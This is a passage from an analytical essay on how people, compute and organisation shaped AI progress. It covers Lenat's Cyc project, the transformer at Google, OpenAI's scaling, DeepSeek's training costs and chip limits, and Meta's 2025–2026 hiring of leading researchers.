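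In 1984 Lenat joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japanese competition, and started Cyc there. Its staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language so that a computer could draw conclusions from them. One example in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

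The staff found such rules by looking for what writers leave out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head is the horse's because barns do not have heads. A Cyc employee would write that down, generalise it to say that animals have heads, and add that a horse has only one, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse. Cyc could then chain rules together to conclude, for example, that a man watching his daughter take her first step is probably smiling, because people love their children, a first step is an achievement, and the achievements of people we love make us happy.

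Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough hand-written rules, it would understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. His first published plan, in 1985, estimated the work at about 150 person-years. A year later he told Time magazine that the project would need 350 to come close to success. By 1995 it had used about 100 person-years and had a million rules. Lenat thought it was approaching the point where it could start to learn by itself, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2016, 21 years later, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready. By 2023 the project had used more than 2,000 person-years and had at least 25 million rules.

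The cost is less certain. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in the mid-1990s to continue the work, claims that Cyc cost $100 million in its first decade. That is hard to reconcile with Lenat's figure of 100 person-years, since it implies $1 million per person-year. The company may be counting other research. Liu's *Cyc* puts the whole project at $200 million, or about $100,000 per person-year, which is much more believable.

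Cyc was also slow to reason from its stored facts. Its general method of proof was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and Lenat's team quietly turned it off around 2013. The cause was the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described forty years earlier. The team worked around this with over 1,100 special-purpose reasoning programs, each fast at one type of problem. This was good engineering, but it meant that programmers had to supply the shortcuts as well as the facts.

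Cycorp found paying customers and stayed in business for decades, which few AI companies of the 1980s managed, but its influence on research was small. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because Cyc was a closed system. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls it a magnificent experiment and admits that he never managed to use it.

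In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus gives the best defence of Cyc, that machines still had to learn to represent and reason about common sense, whatever happened to the project. Lenat may well have chosen an important problem. He correctly said in 1984 that a machine would need a great deal of everyday knowledge, but he was wrong that people would have to write so much of it down before a machine could learn from text. Language models later learned much of it by reading, without any hand-written rules.

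### Why waiting helped one project and not the other

Neural networks needed computing and data, and both became much cheaper while Hinton and his colleagues waited. Cyc mainly needed skilled people to write rules. At about 2,000 working hours a year, the 100 person-years that had produced a million rules by 1995 come to 12 minutes per rule, and the 2,000 person-years that had produced 25 million by 2023 come to just under 10. The calculation is crude, because the same staff also wrote the software. Even so, the time per rule fell by only about a fifth over 28 years, while the price of computing fell many thousandfold.

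Lenat could not solve the problem by hiring more people either. When Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell, which is the strong form of Brooks's law. Lenat and Marcus blame a loss of coherence and longer chains of command. Unlike Li's workers, who needed to understand only one photograph, people writing a new rule for Cyc needed to understand a good deal of the system, because the rule had to fit with the existing ones.

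Persistence can therefore sustain work on a method until the missing inputs become available, but it cannot supply those inputs or improve a poor method. Hinton's career is useful evidence because it lets us compare projects by the same person. He hoped capsule networks would replace convolutional ones and was no less able or determined during the years he spent on them, but very few people use capsule networks.

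By the 1990s, Lenat had a fair reason to prefer neural networks to Cyc, because LeCun's networks were reading real cheques with a measurable error rate and Cyc had no comparable test. But plenty of other experts did not prefer them either. Minsky, whose book had helped make neural networks unpopular, thought highly of Cyc. A funder who relied on the most respected opinion in the field could easily have backed the wrong project.

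### The persistent people nobody remembers

Lenat knew he would probably fail. He wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had started with little chance of success, and PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes his view that anyone with a 2 to 10 per cent chance of dramatically changing the world should take it. Taking such a chance is sensible if the prize is large enough, but most people who do so will fail, which is why stories about winners are misleading.

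Suppose twenty researchers each spend their careers on a different unpopular idea, and each idea has a 5 per cent chance of working. On average one succeeds, and there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. The winner says truthfully in interviews that she never gave up, but few people write about the others, who never gave up either. Someone who studied only the winner would find that persistence always came before success, although 95 per cent of the persistent researchers had failed. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed.

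Cyc is only a partial correction because it is not a typical failure. Lenat was famous before he began, had generous backers and received long obituaries. A more typical case is probably a researcher who persisted with an unsuccessful idea at a small university, published less and less, and retired. Cyc still shows that talent, money and forty years of determination are not enough to guarantee success.

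Persistence can still be worthwhile despite this bias. If an unpopular idea takes twenty years to succeed, nobody who leaves after five will succeed with it, and a field in which everyone follows the fashion will miss it. But the bias does suggest spreading money across more programmes. With the $200 million spent on Cyc, a funder could have supported at least twenty programmes the size of Hinton's for ten years each, provided that universities paid the salaries. Most would presumably have failed, but the funder would not have had to predict which ones.

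## Language models at Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek

Spreading money over many programmes works well while each idea is cheap to test. In the late 2010s, Google's AI researchers divided their computing power among many projects in roughly this way, and one result was the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. This worked much less well for them once the best way forward was to train one model on a huge number of chips. OpenAI, a far smaller organisation, did that first and led the field from 2020 to 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with fewer chips than either, has stayed fairly close behind the leaders since late 2024.

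### Eight authors and eight graphics cards

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Before 2017 the best programs usually read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary, so a computer had to finish with one word before it could start on the next. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares every word directly with the others, calculates how relevant each one is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. A computer can make all the comparisons at once, which suits graphics processors.

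Eight people at Google wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. According to a footnote, they contributed equally and their names are listed in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed relying on attention alone, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer worked out important parts of the calculation. The others, including an intern, Aidan Gomez, tested variants and wrote much of the software. Attention itself had come from Bengio's group in Montreal about three years earlier.

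The largest model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. That is not much more equipment than Krizhevsky had in his bedroom, so a small group could try the idea without disrupting the rest of the company's work.

### From four authors to more than 250

OpenAI published GPT-1 a year later, in a paper with four authors. They took the part of the transformer that produces text, trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 books, and then adapted it to particular tasks. The training took a month, again on eight graphics processors.

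| Model | Organisation | Published | Named authors or contributors | Training compute (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | 8 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 4 | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 31 | 3 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 67 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | More than 250 | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | More than 900 | About 5 × 10²⁵ |
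| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | About 200 | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini because the companies published none. For GPT-3, PaLM and DeepSeek-V3, the usual rule of thumb gives a good approximation. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (adjustable weight) that the model uses on that token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

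Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI's list of contributors grew more than sixtyfold and its training compute about 250,000-fold. The work also became more specialised. On GPT-3, some people filtered the text, others wrote the software that spread the model over thousands of chips, and others designed the tests.

Earlier results from a small team helped OpenAI win the money that later paid for a large one. In Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and ran its engineering, describes the final meeting before Microsoft's first investment. He demonstrated a new version of GPT-2 and had to let Microsoft's executives type in whatever they liked. GPT-2 had six authors, and its design was so ordinary that Luan and its lead author, Alec Radford, expected established researchers to complain that it contained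 nothing new.

### What an author list leaves out

Author counts are a poor measure of research labour. Someone who helped for a week counts the same as someone who worked on the model for two years. Companies also differ in whom they include. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits more than 120 people under business and compliance alone, while the transformer paper credits nobody for such work, although Google employed lawyers in 2017. The lists usually omit the people who designed the chips and the contractors who labelled the data.

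Part of the growth in contributor numbers also has little to do with discovery. GPT-4 was a product as well as a research result, and its contributors include people who worked on safety testing and deployment. Whitfill and Wu's staff totals for four laboratories, which come from commercial data, likewise do not separate researchers from operations and product staff.

### Google's market for chips

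Luan later moved to Google and led its work on language models for about a year. By his account, Google Brain, the company's main AI research group, allocated its chips through an internal market. Researchers received credits to buy computing time at a price that depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work.

If each of 19 colleagues had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only 1.4 per cent. The true odds were surely better, because colleagues talk to each other and a manager can overrule them. But nobody had a strong commercial reason to give up a working project for someone else's risky one.

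While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Google would build such a model first, because it had more computers, the inventors of the underlying methods, and Shazeer, who had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters. He says that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, the chips it designs for neural networks, it would have "destroyed" OpenAI.

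Luan helped run the winning side and is not a neutral witness, but Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told the same podcast, Latent Space, in 2026 that he would "somewhat" agree. Dean said he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to divide the company's resources. Brain and the rest of Google Research had separate efforts on language models and on models that also handled images. DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, had its own. Dean thought this split up the best people as well as the compute. He proposed a single model that would handle text and images from the start, which became Gemini.

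Brain's way of working suited the years from 2012 to 2017, which Luan describes as a period when a researcher and three best friends could write a paper that changed the world. An internal market is a sensible way to share computers among many such groups. The freedom Brain gave its researchers made it easy to invent the transformer, but hard to train a very large one.

### Why divided compute is only part of the explanation

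By April 2022 Google had trained PaLM with about eight times the compute of GPT-3, so it could clearly run very large jobs, but it still did not lead. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 that summer, with about eight times the compute of PaLM, and released ChatGPT in November. Google had built capable chatbots before then but was reluctant to let the public use them. Shazeer left in 2021 after the company declined to release one he had worked on. The division of compute therefore probably explains 2020 better than 2022, when caution about releasing products also mattered.

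Google's leaders also seem to have believed in larger models. Jeff Dean wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks on parallel computers, and he had been trying to build larger networks at Google since 2011. He may have believed in scale in general but been unwilling to stop dozens of other projects for one language model.

DeepMind seems to have been much less permissive than Brain. The newsletter essay *Google* quotes a former senior engineer who told WIRED that Dean let people at Brain do what they wanted, while DeepMind under its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "felt like an army". DeepMind also had Google's money, but it put its largest efforts into games and scientific problems such as protein structure, and published its first very large language model only in December 2021. An organisation can therefore concentrate its resources and still be late to language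 models if it concentrates them on other problems.

OpenAI could have made the same mistake. When Luan arrived, it was putting a lot of effort into a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by trial and error. He now thinks learning from scratch this way is a terrible route to general intelligence, because a model can start by imitating what people have already written. He says his job was to move resources to the projects that were starting to work and close some of the others. Part of OpenAI's advantage was that it could change its main research direction quickly.

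### One team at Google

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the aim was one focused team backed by the company's computing resources, according to Fortune (2023). This was close to what Dean had asked for in his memo, although he moved out of management.

Google's merged laboratory caught up. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) treats Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leading closed model for knowledge, ahead of DeepSeek's own model. Google's recovery supports the view that divided resources had held it back, but the company was also spending far more on AI by then, and ChatGPT had given it an urgent reason to compete.

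Several people who had made Google strong left after it became more focused. In August 2026 Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's early computing infrastructure, announced they were starting an independent company. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with them. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory from Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

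SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, concludes that Google can no longer keep its best researchers, and points to the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Hassabis, Pichai presents the changes as a way to move faster and mentions talent and computing among Google's strengths. It is too early to tell who is right, since Google announced Gemini 4 only at the end of September. Famous researchers can now raise billions elsewhere, so their departures do not prove that the merger drove them out.

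### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became famous for building strong models with limited resources. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the network consists of small subnetworks called "experts", only a few of which process each token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, which must constantly exchange data.

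American export controls made it harder for DeepSeek to train its models, because the Nvidia chip it used, the H800, was a version for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating, and stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16.

DeepSeek's report, quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), says the training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million. With 2,048 chips, the training would take about 57 days.

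The calculation is correct, but it covers only the final training. It leaves out the earlier research and experiments, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out, and it also omits salaries and the cost of preparing the data. A laboratory also needs its chips for the rest of the year to test ideas for the next model. At the same price, 2,048 chips would cost about $36 million for a full year. Nobody could have developed V3 for $5.6 million, though someone who already knew every design choice in it could perhaps have repeated the training for that amount.

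The reported cost of R1, the model that made DeepSeek widely known in January 2025, is also incomplete. R1 is a version of V3 trained further to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at only $294,000, which excludes the $5.6 million for training V3 and the research behind both models.

### Money, chips and staff

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made his money from a hedge fund called High-Flyer. The fund paid for DeepSeek entirely, and the company had no plans at the time to raise money elsewhere, according to *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's translation of a July 2024 interview. Liang said then that the bans on shipping advanced chips were the problem, and that money never had been.

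DeepSeek was still small when it released R1, with press estimates of its staff ranging from 150 to 200. Liang said in the 2024 interview that he hired mainly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, interns who were finishing their doctorates, and people a few years out of university. As an example of how they worked, he described a young researcher who became interested in alternatives to the usual attention calculation. DeepSeek formed a team around his idea, which took months to get working. The resulting method reduced the memory a model needs and became part of V3.

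At a meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang again discussed what limits DeepSeek. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but one of the company's institutional investors vouched for its contents, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) in the newspaper National Business Daily.

According to the transcript, Liang said talent was not the bottleneck. He thought any shortage of AI specialists would pass in two or three years, as shortages of web developers and pilots had. DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and he bought every chip he could find at a reasonable price. A summary of the transcript, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), adds that DeepSeek was using one-twentieth of the American computing power to try to catch up.

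Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its AI chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. But the limit on chips is not absolute. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that Liang also told investors the company could get some "noncompliant" chips.

Liang was raising 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, so he had a good reason to tell investors that his people were excellent and only needed more equipment. He also partly contradicted himself. In the translation published by The Low Down, he said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, partly because the company could not afford as much expert labelling as its American rivals. He later said that labelling was limited by time, and that neither money nor chips would speed it up. If half of a laboratory's best researchers are preparing training examples, it is in some sense short of skilled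 labour, even if it has no trouble hiring.

Liang told the same investors that exploratory research needs very few chips and mainly needs ideas. This claim is more convincing because it did not help his case for funding. DeepSeek therefore tries to leave at least half of its employees' time unassigned, sets no performance targets and rarely asks for overtime. This freedom resembles Google Brain's, but DeepSeek pursues few large projects, so its researchers' small experiments do not compete with twenty giant models.

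Liang also criticised China's AI industry for the same reason Dean had criticised Google. He said far too many Chinese companies were training the same kind of general model, while the United States had perhaps three such companies and could concentrate its resources.

### How far DeepSeek is behind

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released as a preview in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3. That is less than half the estimate for GPT-4, a much weaker model. Better methods and data have clearly reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability. DeepSeek could also learn from other laboratories' successes, and OpenAI has accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models.

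If V4-Pro's training was as efficient as V3's, it needed about 8 million GPU hours, which the 20,000 chips Liang described could complete in about 17 days. At DeepSeek's current scale, the shortage of chips therefore probably limits how many large experiments researchers can run more than it limits final training. It also rules out much larger models. Liang estimated that a model with 800 billion active parameters, sixteen times as many as V4-Pro, would take 50,000 of Nvidia's latest chips or 200,000 of Huawei's.

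The shortage has also influenced what DeepSeek works on. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and a tenth of the working memory that the previous version needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, published in September 2026, describes further work on compressing that memory. Liang thinks American companies have not developed the same skill because they do not have to.

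*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that DeepSeek's model trails the leading closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests. Liang told investors the gap was 12 to 18 months. The two estimates may not conflict, because standard tests cover only part of what a model can do, and the report also places V4 slightly behind the best closed models on tasks that require many independent steps. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed by about three months on average. Estimates based on public tests probably understate the gap a little, since developers know which tests they will face. DeepSeek also made its comparison before OpenAI and Google released new flagship models in September 2026.

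DeepSeek was less than a year behind OpenAI, a small gap for a company with perhaps a twentieth of the computing power. But DeepSeek had the easier task of following, because OpenAI had already spent the money to show that very large language models worked and that reasoning could be trained.

### Choosing a direction and backing it

Comparing OpenAI with Google's two laboratories suggests that concentrated compute and a good choice of direction complemented each other around 2020. Brain had the transformer and people who wanted to enlarge it, but divided its chips among many projects. DeepMind was more disciplined, but concentrated on other problems. OpenAI concentrated its compute on enlarging the transformer and produced GPT-3. These are only three cases, and the evidence for DeepMind's discipline comes largely from one anonymous engineer.

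Small teams did very well when a decisive experiment needed eight graphics processors, as with the transformer and GPT-1. DeepSeek's new attention method began with one person. There is little evidence here that a small team can lead once the experiment needs thousands of chips. DeepSeek is small compared with Google, but V3 still has about six times as many listed contributors as GPT-3.

The importance of individual talent is harder to judge. Google had Shazeer, who was as able as anyone at OpenAI and wanted to build the right thing, so talent alone was not enough. But OpenAI's decision to concentrate depended partly on its own researchers. Luan gives much of the credit to Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, who kept telling colleagues that data centres would cover the world. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, where he worked until 2015, he might have persuaded it to do the same,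 or he might have had to spend his time asking 20 colleagues for their chips.

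## Meta's hiring of leading researchers, 2025–2026

In spring 2025 Meta had plenty of money and computers but a disappointing language model. It then spent billions of dollars to bring in a few dozen people, most of them from its rivals. This is a fairly good test of the claim that a few people decide the pace of AI research, because Meta already had the money and computers that other laboratories complained of lacking. The test is imperfect because Meta also reorganised its AI work and nearly doubled its capital spending. Economists who study star scientists prefer to look at unexpected deaths, to avoid confusing a scientist's effect with that of other changes.

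### Where Llama 4 stood

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Maverick scores 133.0, compared with 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time. OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 147.1 ten days later.

DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, almost the same as Maverick, and DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that Llama 4 was training on a cluster of more than 100,000 chips. Maverick's final training needed only a fraction of that capacity, but a shortage of chips can hardly explain why Meta was no further ahead.

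Much of the gap arose because Maverick did not reason at length before it answered. The best model that also lacked this ability, GPT-4.5, was less than five points ahead of it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which it built from V3, scored 6.6 points higher than V3. DeepSeek had published an outline of the method in January 2025, so Meta could have read about it without hiring anybody.

Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. It had also been losing researchers. The first Llama paper had 14 authors, and Business Insider found in May 2025 that only three still worked at Meta.

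### The recruits and their pay

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. At the end of the month Mark Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named 11 recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the speech company Sesame. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the laboratory's chief scientist. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired more than 50 people by August, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google.

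The Scale deal is public, but most of the famous pay figures are unconfirmed. Bloomberg, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal all relied on unnamed sources for them.

| Recipient | Reported offer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed OpenAI staff | Signing bonuses of $100 million | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, speaking publicly |
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | Over $200 million across several years | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
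| Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | About $250 million over four years | The New York Times, unnamed sources |
| Andrew Tulloch, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | The Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources; Meta called the account inaccurate |

Altman had an obvious interest in making Meta look desperate. Lucas Beyer, whom Meta hired from OpenAI with two colleagues, denied that they had received $100 million for signing. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few senior people had offers on that scale, which partly confirms the claim. Meta's finance chief told investors in July 2025 that pay would be the second-largest cause of the company's rising costs in 2026. The largest packages probably existed but were not typical, and much of their value depended on Meta's share price and on the recruit staying for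 years.

Researchers had reasons besides money to join Meta. Zuckerberg said those he was recruiting wanted as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

In August 2025 Wang divided the organisation into four parts. A small group called TBD Lab would train the main models, and the other three would handle long-term research, products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organisation but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, which is Brooks's argument about coordination.

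Some recruits left quickly, and at least two returned to OpenAI within a month. The best-known person to leave Meta was Yann LeCun, who had founded its research laboratory in 2013. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build systems that learn how the physical world works. His departure is weak evidence that Meta could manage without its best people, because he had not led the work on Llama and did not believe language models would reach human-level intelligence.

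### From Llama 4 to Muse

Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4 and a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the laboratory. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 52 points on its Intelligence Index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and judged that Meta had essentially closed the gap in a single release (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Epoch's index is less favourable to Meta. All the scores below come from one edition of that index.

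| Date | Meta's model | Score | Best rival at the time | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 11.6 |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 6.0 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 8.2 |

The delay in months changed less than the gap in points. A rival had first passed Maverick's score about seven months before Maverick came out. The delay was just under five months for Muse Spark and seven again for Muse Spark 1.1. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so the difference between five and seven months may mean nothing. But the day before Muse Spark came out, Meta's best public model was about 19 months behind. The new laboratory therefore stopped a rapid decline and put Meta back roughly where it had been with Llama 4.

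Meta kept gaining after that. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the September version 61 points on the Intelligence Index, eight more than Muse Spark 1.1 had on the same version of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66, Claude Opus 5 had 63, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 also had 61. Most of the improvement over the August model came from tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as office work and programming, which had been a weakness in April. These scores can't be compared with the 52 from April because Artificial Analysis often revises its index. Its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gives the unchanged original Muse Spark only 43.

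By September 2026, about 14 months after the hiring began, Meta was in the leading group but not first. OpenAI began releasing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, the next day. In October, Meta's larger Muse Wonder Full scored 56, ahead of Astra's 53 and two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

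### Ability, borrowed knowledge or more computers

Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company planned to spend $115–135 billion that year. Some of the recovery must be due to this money, though it probably matters more for Muse Wonder than for Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained the newer models at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power, and that a larger base model helped them with unfamiliar tasks.

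Meta emphasised better methods for Muse Spark. It spent nine months rebuilding the first stage of training, changing the model's design, the training procedure and the choice of data, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model and its first without open weights*. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Meta's claim that the new system could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Nobody outside Meta has checked the figure. If it is roughly right, the better methods helped Meta as much as a tenfold increase in computing would have with the old ones.

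It is harder to say whether those methods came from the recruits' ability or from what they already knew. Someone who has spent three years at OpenAI knows which approaches failed there, and can save a new employer months of experiments without taking any documents or having any new ideas. This knowledge loses its value within a year or two as methods change, whereas ability lasts.

OpenAI's results suggest that knowledge was a large part of what Meta gained from its new hires. OpenAI lost more than 20 people to Meta in the summer of 2025, yet it held the record on Epoch's index for all but about three weeks from August 2025 to June 2026. If those people's ability alone had set the pace, OpenAI should have slowed noticeably. They seem to have been worth more to a laboratory that lacked their knowledge than to one where hundreds of colleagues shared it. However, OpenAI was also buying more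 computers in those months, which could have hidden some of the loss.

Other companies caught up without hiring the way Meta did. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out a week after Muse Spark 1.1 and scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, three points more than Meta's model. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, also Chinese, was one point behind Muse Spark 1.3 in September. Neither company is known to have offered anyone $100 million. They may have had cheaper ways to learn from the leaders, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output. But their success means Meta's hiring campaign was at most one way to catch up.

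The campaign is also better evidence of Meta's position than of the speed of the whole field. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta helps Meta at OpenAI's expense. The move speeds up the field only if the researcher gets more done in the new job, or if an extra competitor makes everyone work faster. Epoch finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, with no visible jump after the hiring.

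### What a small improvement is worth

A pay package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for AI research, the researcher has to make that computing only about 0.6 per cent more productive to cover the cost. At a company that spends $100 million a year, the same researcher would have to make it 62.5 per cent more productive, which is hardly plausible. Offers of this size therefore make sense only for companies with enormous computing budgets, and they became common as those budgets grew.

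A leader can improve a group's research by choosing better experiments. If a group uses $500 million of computing a year and one experiment in five produces a useful result, a leader who raises that to one in four gives it 25 per cent more useful results. Without that leader, the group would need another $125 million of computing a year to get the same number.

Delay is also expensive, because servers worth $30 billion that last five years lose $500 million of their value every month, whether or not their owner has a good model to run on them. A team that shortens a delay by two months saves $1 billion, not counting any extra sales.

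On these numbers, the recruits' pay added modestly to Meta's costs. Even if the 50 recruits had averaged $50 million a year, which is probably too high, their pay would have totalled $2.5 billion, or about 3.5 per cent of Meta's capital spending in 2025. Meta paid far more in the Scale deal, but it also received a stake of nearly half the company.

The calculation's weak point is that a company has to know beforehand who will produce the improvement. Nobody can measure a 0.6 per cent change in a laboratory's productivity when everything else there is changing too. When several companies bid for the same person, the one that overestimates that person most tends to win. Such pay can be rational by this calculation, but Meta may still have chosen the wrong people.

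### How much better is the best judgement?

Forecasters care about the same question because AI might one day supply the judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats research taste as a separate factor in the model of AI progress it published in December 2025. In the model, programming work and experimental compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. A company that runs 1,000 experiments a month and doubles its taste learns as much as one that runs 2,000 with the old taste. In the model, faster programming makes up for a shortage of chips much less than better taste does.

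The forecasts depend heavily on how much better the best researchers are than the median one. If their experiments are three times as valuable, AI systems that improve from median research taste to the best human level will get three times as much from each experiment, and a tenfold gap would mean a tenfold gain. A real laboratory would gain less, because its best people already choose many of the important experiments.

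The AI Futures Project has to estimate the size of the gap mainly by judgement. The evidence is indirect because no AI company has published a comparison of what its best and median researchers learn from the same amount of computing.

William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, counted scientists' publications at several laboratories in 1957 and found that a few people published many times as much as most of their colleagues. He explained the gap by treating a scientist's output as the product of their ability at eight steps, including finding a good problem, working on it and recognising a worthwhile result. Someone who is 50 per cent better at every step will produce about 25 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). However, only some of the steps involve taste, and someone who is 50 per cent better only at finding the problem and recognising the result would produce 2.25 times as much.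 The number of papers scientists publish is also a poor measure of what they discovered.

In a more direct test in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed 25 experts pairs of research ideas about language models and asked which had worked better in published experiments. The experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained for the task and allowed to search earlier papers was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The experts were not chosen as the best in the world, and picking between two finished ideas is only a small part of research taste. Still, if ordinary experts do no better than chance, even a modest amount of real taste would be valuable, and luck would be easy to mistake for taste.

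Meta's offers were dozens of times what an ordinary researcher earns, but a large gap in pay doesn't require a large gap in ability. Suppose an ordinary researcher makes a $10 billion computing budget 0.5 per cent more productive and a star makes it 1.1 per cent more productive. The star is only about twice as good but is worth $60 million a year more to the company. The ordinary researcher earns perhaps $1 million, because many other people could do that job equally well.

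## Studies of team size and of the loss of leading scientists

A company like Meta changes too many things at once for researchers to isolate how much its people contributed. Studies of other sciences have larger samples. Some compare millions of papers by small and large teams, and others follow fields and universities that lost leading scientists to death or political persecution. Very little of this work is about AI, so its value here depends on how closely AI research resembles research in biology or physics.

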